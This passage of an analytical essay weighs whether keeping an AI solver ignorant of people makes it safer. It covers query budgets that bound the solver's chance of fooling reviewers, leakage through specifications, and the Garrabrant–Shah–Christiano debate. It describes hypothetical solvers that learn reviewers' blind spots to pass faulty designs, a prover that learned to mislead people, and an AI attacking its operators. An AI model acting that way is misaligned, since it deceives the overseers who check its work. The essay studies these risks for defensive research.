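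Standard wording removes habits of style but not the subject of the request. Pham and colleagues had software rewrite conversations in a uniform formal style, and separately had a language model hide names and unusual phrasing. Neither meaningfully changed how often they could identify users. Standardization should work better when it removes a choice altogether, as a form with three numerical fields does. Random changes to the text can provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but Pham and colleagues note that these methods have to balance privacy against usefulness. In a formal specification, for example, randomly changing the noise limit would change the task.

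Fixed query lists prevent people from changing their queries in response to the solver's answers. Engineers could write 200 fan specifications in advance and run them all unchanged. The list would still reflect the engineers' interests, but an inspector could read all of it before the solver did. Customers could instead choose from a standard menu. A choice among 64 tasks reveals at most six bits, however unusual the customer is. Both arrangements suit routine work but work poorly for people who discover what they want by looking at results.

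**Query budgets** limit the number of verdicts or choices the solver receives. A budget may have to be small. Suppose a solver with no information about the reviewers has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a faulty design that they would approve. After *b* yes-or-no verdicts, it has received one of 2*ᵇ* possible sequences, so there are at most 2*ᵇ* designs it could submit next. The chance that its next design is faulty but would be approved is therefore at most 2*ᵇ* in a million.

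| Yes-or-no verdicts received | Highest possible chance of fooling the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3.3% |
| 20 | No useful limit |

This is a worst case, in which every verdict reveals as much as possible about the reviewers' blind spots. Verdicts that mostly concern airflow would help the solver much less. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and ten verdicts are very few for a hospital that wants to improve a design.

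The hospital can allow many more attempts at the same level of risk if the reviewers give no reasons and stop at the first design they accept. Until then, the only feedback the solver has received is that all its earlier designs failed. Its attempts therefore follow a single sequence, and the chance that one of the first 1,000 fools the reviewers is at most 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 percent. The solver gets no help in improving its designs, though an automatic checker could provide some by reporting airflow and noise.

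### There is only one humanity to sample

These calculations set upper limits. Measuring how much a solver actually knows about people is difficult, as a commenter on Christiano's post explains. Mutual information describes how two things vary together, and researchers have only one world to observe. To measure it for "what humans are like", they would need to repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of humans, then test whether the solver's internal states differed to match.

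The commenter considers training a second AI system to extract facts about humans from the solver's internal states. If the second system correctly outputs that people dislike high-pitched noise, it may have found this in the solver or learned it elsewhere. Researchers could give it too little time or computing power to learn such facts by itself, but the solver might contain the information in a form that such a limited system can't read.

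Researchers would also have to decide what counts as information about people. A solver may know, as every engineer does, that hot air rises, but it could have learned this from physics alone. A useful measure would have to count only what the solver could not have worked out from its technical field.

Narrower questions are easier to test because individual people vary. Researchers could check whether a solver's internal states reveal which of 50 customers sent a request, or which of two reviewers graded its last design. They could also train copies of a solver on requests from simulated customers, giving each copy's customers different random tastes, and test whether an outside program could recover those tastes from the copy. This would measure how much the interface leaks about the differences the researchers built in, but it would not detect leaks about anything all the simulated customers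 shared with their designers.

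## Does leakage through the interface defeat the restriction?

Some information about people will reach almost any solver that does useful work for them. If the restriction is meant to keep the solver completely ignorant of people, a single noise limit defeats it. Garrabrant wants a less strict rule, one that limits what the solver may think about and that overseers can enforce by inspecting the solver. Shah doubts that a solver under such a rule would be useful enough, and Christiano doubts that hiding facts would keep working as AI improves.

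### A line that overseers can enforce

When Garrabrant calls modeling people "close" to manipulating them, he mainly means that somebody inspecting the solver's internal workings would struggle to tell harmless predictions about people from dangerous ones. He doesn't claim that all reasoning about people is dangerous. Predicting that a ward manager will want a quieter fan is harmless, while predicting that she will never ask about its bearings could be a step toward deceiving her. The two are hard to tell apart because they draw on the same knowledge.

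In a written exchange with Shah in early February 2021, he suggested drawing a different line, with all the dangerous behavior on one side and enough useful behavior on the other to achieve something important. The line doesn't have to permit every kind of good behavior. "Think about better transistors, and don't even start thinking about people" might be such a line. It forbids many harmless thoughts, but overseers might be able to enforce it on a system much more capable than themselves.

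On this view, leakage does the most damage when it gives the solver legitimate reasons to think about people. Suppose inspection software raises an alarm whenever a solver seems to be thinking about them. In 10,000 fan jobs, reasoning about human hearing might cause 50 alarms, and engineers could investigate each one. But almost all of 10,000 transit jobs would cause an alarm, because passengers are part of the task. The engineers would then have to judge which thoughts about passengers were legitimate, and Garrabrant sees no hope of doing that reliably.

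Shah treats this as a matter of degree. He argues that knowledge of people would help with any task at least slightly, since a system could learn something useful just from humans' decision to build it. He also points out that a system whose work satisfies people must contain some information about what they want, so no audit of useful work can be completely independent.

Some dangers depend on how much information about people leaks. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. A few leaked facts about hearing could not produce such a model. Other dangers depend more on how a system uses the information. If a system accurately represents people's values and tries to satisfy them, an outsider could gain by threatening what those people value. A fan solver given a noise limit creates no such opportunity.

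Garrabrant can accept much of what Shah says, because he doesn't propose zero mutual information as the test. He thinks the right test needs a concept nobody has invented yet, which he provisionally calls "logical mutual information". He compares the idea to a method for keeping race out of credit scores. Developers check whether a second program can work out an applicant's race from the scoring system's internal state, then train the scoring system to prevent this. Garrabrant would want something similar for thoughts about people, but much more reliable.

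The two also agree that a system is harder to oversee when its legitimate work resembles manipulation, though Shah is more optimistic that oversight can cope. An experiment could test this by training some solvers to exploit a simulated reviewer's blind spots and others to work honestly, then asking inspectors who don't know which is which to find the cheats. It would have two versions, and the honest solvers would have a good reason to model the reviewer only in the second. Much better detection in the first version would support Garrabrant. Researchers could then add legitimate information about the reviewer a little at a time. A gradual decline in detection would suggest that the amount of information matters most, while a sudden collapse after one type was added would suggest that that type does.

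### Where the missing information comes from

Shah's main objection, in a 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, was that avoiding human models limits how useful an AI system can be. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with that much information understands people well, so it has a human model even if nobody deliberately gave it one. Shah compared Siri, which he thought was probably still following hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. He accepted that tools with formal specifications might be useful without modeling people, but he expected their usefulness to be limited too.

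He also warned that a system can infer too much from a few bits of information. An instruction to avoid large effects on the world rules out some plans without identifying the one people want. A system that treated this instruction as its whole goal might never do anything.

A formal specification can supply some of these bits. If a solver could produce 1,048,576 different fans, it would take 20 bits to single out one.

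| Requirement | Share of fans that meet it | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum airflow | 1 in 16 | 4 bits |
| Maximum diameter | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| Maximum noise | 1 in 32 | 5 bits |

If the requirements are independent, together they supply 11 bits and leave 512 fans. If the hospital would accept any of these, the specification is sufficient and a human model would add nothing. If only one of them is right, perhaps because of how it looks or how easily staff can clean it, identifying it takes another 9 bits. People could supply those bits by writing more requirements or choosing from a list, or the solver could predict what they would choose.

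For this one fan, a written noise limit is as useful as a prediction that patients will complain. But if the hospital next wants a bedside lamp, understanding what keeps people awake would help the solver design it, while a limit on fan noise would not. The solver could also apply that understanding to the engineers who review its designs, which it could hardly do with a noise limit.

Shah's argument is therefore strongest for open-ended work, where people would have to write out their wishes again for every new kind of request. It is weaker for engineering tasks in which physics determines most of the answer. Asking for the quietest fan that moves enough air takes only a few bits if the solver's language already has terms for noise and airflow, because the solver can work out the blade shape.

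The evidence is mixed. AlphaGeometry 2 became very good at contest geometry after training on synthetic data, so at least one technical field needed little information from people. And a model of people doesn't guarantee that a system will recover what they left unsaid. Aletheia misinterpreted 50 Erdős questions, correctly answering versions that nobody had intended. But neither result comes from comparing two solvers that differ only in what they know about people.

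To make that comparison, researchers could train two copies of a solver on the same engineering data and give both the same specifications, but give only one a model of its users' preferences. Scoring the designs on qualities that users cared about but nobody had written down would measure the performance that Shah expects the restricted copy to lose. Researchers could also measure the safety that the restriction provides by testing how well each copy predicts reviewers' mistakes. Repeating both tests with longer specifications would show whether the extra text closes the performance gap, and whether it also gives the restricted copy the knowledge its builders meant to withhold.

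### Building a model of people from fragments

Christiano objected that the builders would be trying to keep a fixed set of facts from a learner that gets better and better at working them out. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

Christiano compared the problem to cryptography. A well-designed cipher stays secure even if an attacker knows how it works, because only the key has to stay secret. Facts about people make a poor key because nobody can replace them after a leak. He was more hopeful about defenses that can grow with the AI, such as adding other AI systems to the training process to keep it too complex for the AI being trained to predict. Above all, he wanted methods that work even if an AI understands both people and its own training.

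*Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) describes ARIA's original gatekeeper as "a mathematical box that can contain a powerful genie". Its proofs were not meant to depend on keeping the AI ignorant of people.

Shah worries that a vastly more capable system with goals of its own would quickly learn about people, which leads to the same conclusion. A general problem-solver must also be able to teach itself skills that nobody built in, and manipulation could be one of them. Controlling the interface carefully would help only while it remained the system's main source of information.

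Even a very capable solver can't learn more about its particular reviewers than its inputs contain. But if the inputs contain 200 bits about them, a strong solver might use nearly all of those bits, while a weak one might miss most. So a limit that is safe for today's solver may not be safe for its successor, even if people send it the same specifications.

A solver could also work out some things without any leak. At the 2021 discussion, an audience member suggested that an AI that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it, without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents is risky, though less so than reasoning about humans. He was unsure whether any very powerful system could avoid it, and said that if none could, many plans would probably fail. Shah would forbid such reasoning. A solver that designs fans doesn't need it, but one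 that designs secure computer networks has to consider what attackers might do.

Another member of the audience pointed out that pure reasoning can reveal only so much about people, because chance has played a large part in shaping human psychology. A solver might deduce that most agents would rather not lose their resources, but without data about engineers it could hardly deduce which faults a tired engineer overlooks in a drawing.

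Some evidence comes from attempts to keep a language model from learning about a single topic. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), *Deep Ignorance* trained versions of an open-source model on data that left out harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, such as information related to bioweapons. The filtered models were less able to produce harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks. The protection was also harder to remove by altering the model afterward.

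This is encouraging for domain-restricted AI, because the models did not fully reconstruct the missing knowledge from everything else they had read. But far more human writing is about people than about bioweapons, so a filter that removed everything informative about people would leave very little ordinary text. The result is more relevant to a solver trained on simulations, whose builders would have to keep out only occasional traces of people. It also can't show what a far more capable system could reconstruct.

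The "sneaky" prover is less reassuring because it learned to mislead people without any human ratings. But it had already learned from human text, so a solver trained only on simulations would be a better test.

Researchers could test whether more capable solvers infer more from the same information by training solvers of several sizes on simulated physics and then showing them all the same archive of real specifications. Each solver would predict which designs the customers later chose. If accuracy stopped improving as the solvers got larger, builders could limit what a solver learned by limiting the archive. If accuracy kept rising, each new generation would need a smaller archive to be equally safe. The researchers should also combine specifications from different fields, since fragments that reveal little separately may reveal more together.

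### How long does the restriction have to hold?

Garrabrant wants people to depend on domain-restricted AI only temporarily. In one plan, which he called silly, a restricted system works out how to turn Jupiter into a computer. People then use that computer to get advice from AI by safer methods that would need far too much computing power today. The plan illustrates why he could tolerate some leakage, because the restriction has to last only until the system has done enough to make something better possible.

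Nobody has described a realistic version of that plan. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even a system that was superhuman at proving theorems or building objects atom by atom would not obviously lead to a better future. Someone would still have to decide what to prove or build, and giving everyone access to it wouldn't ensure that the results reflected their values.

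Shah does not object to postponing the harder problem, but he doubts that a restricted system would come first. In 2019 he argued that research on avoiding human models would matter mainly if one developer gained a sudden, large lead, or if the world agreed not to build the more useful unrestricted systems. In the first case, the developer would have to use its restricted AI to secure its position. The AI could not predict how society would react to its proposals, so people would have to make the plans themselves and use the AI for particular inventions.

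A commenter on Arbital is also skeptical and writes that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter thinks this would require exceptional coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative for controlling AI. Later developments mostly support this prediction for general research. Mathematicians now get many of their results from general-purpose models, and ARIA expects such models to search for its proofs. But the objection is much weaker when somebody wants a tool for a single job. A hospital can buy a restricted fan solver without persuading anyone else to give up general-purpose AI, just as biologists use AlphaFold.

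The longer people use a restricted system, the more reliable the restriction has to be. If a solver had a constant 2 percent chance each year of learning enough to deceive its reviewers, the total chance would be about 10 percent over five years and 64 percent over fifty. Regular resets could lower the yearly chance, but upgrades to the solver could raise it.

Researchers could run a small-scale test of Garrabrant's hope that useful work will come before serious leakage. They would list in advance the engineering problems that would count as enough useful work, then have a solver with a memory work through them for simulated customers. At regular intervals, they would test how well the solver could predict which faulty designs the customers would approve. If it usually finished the list before it got good at these predictions, a temporary restriction would look reasonable for that kind of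 work. If it learned the customers' weaknesses first, the builders would need more frequent resets or a shorter list.

### Proposals that allow knowledge of people

In a more recent proposal called Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI will know about people and try to remove any reason for it to use that knowledge against them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that forms hypotheses about the world and uses them to estimate the probability of different answers to a question. The system is supposed to have no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation. Bengio wrote in TIME that its model of the world might include what is known about human psychology.

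LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, has since described how it would train the system. The system would learn from human writing, but its training data would distinguish facts from claims. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, only direct measurements, program outputs and proven mathematical results would count as facts. Everything else would be attributed to its source as a claim. For example, a fan's measured noise level would be a fact, while "patients find this fan quiet" would be the manufacturer's claim. LawZero also wants training to give the system no incentive to influence events through its predictions.

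Leakage cannot defeat this design, because its safety doesn't depend on hiding people from the system. In that respect it meets Christiano's demand for methods that still work when the system models humans well. But its builders would have to show that training had not given the system any goals about the effects of its predictions. Inspection would be harder than for a solver limited to physics, because much of the system's reasoning about people would be legitimate.

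Bengio and colleagues consider how the system could start pursuing goals anyway, either because someone modified it or because such behavior emerged unexpectedly. They argue that removing one of the ingredients of agency should be enough to prevent this, but they restrict two in case one restriction fails. Domain restriction could be another such precaution. A predictor that answered only engineering questions, and had learned only from simulations and measurements, would know little about people and would also be designed to have no reason to manipulate them. A leak in its interface would then be dangerous only if that design had failed too.
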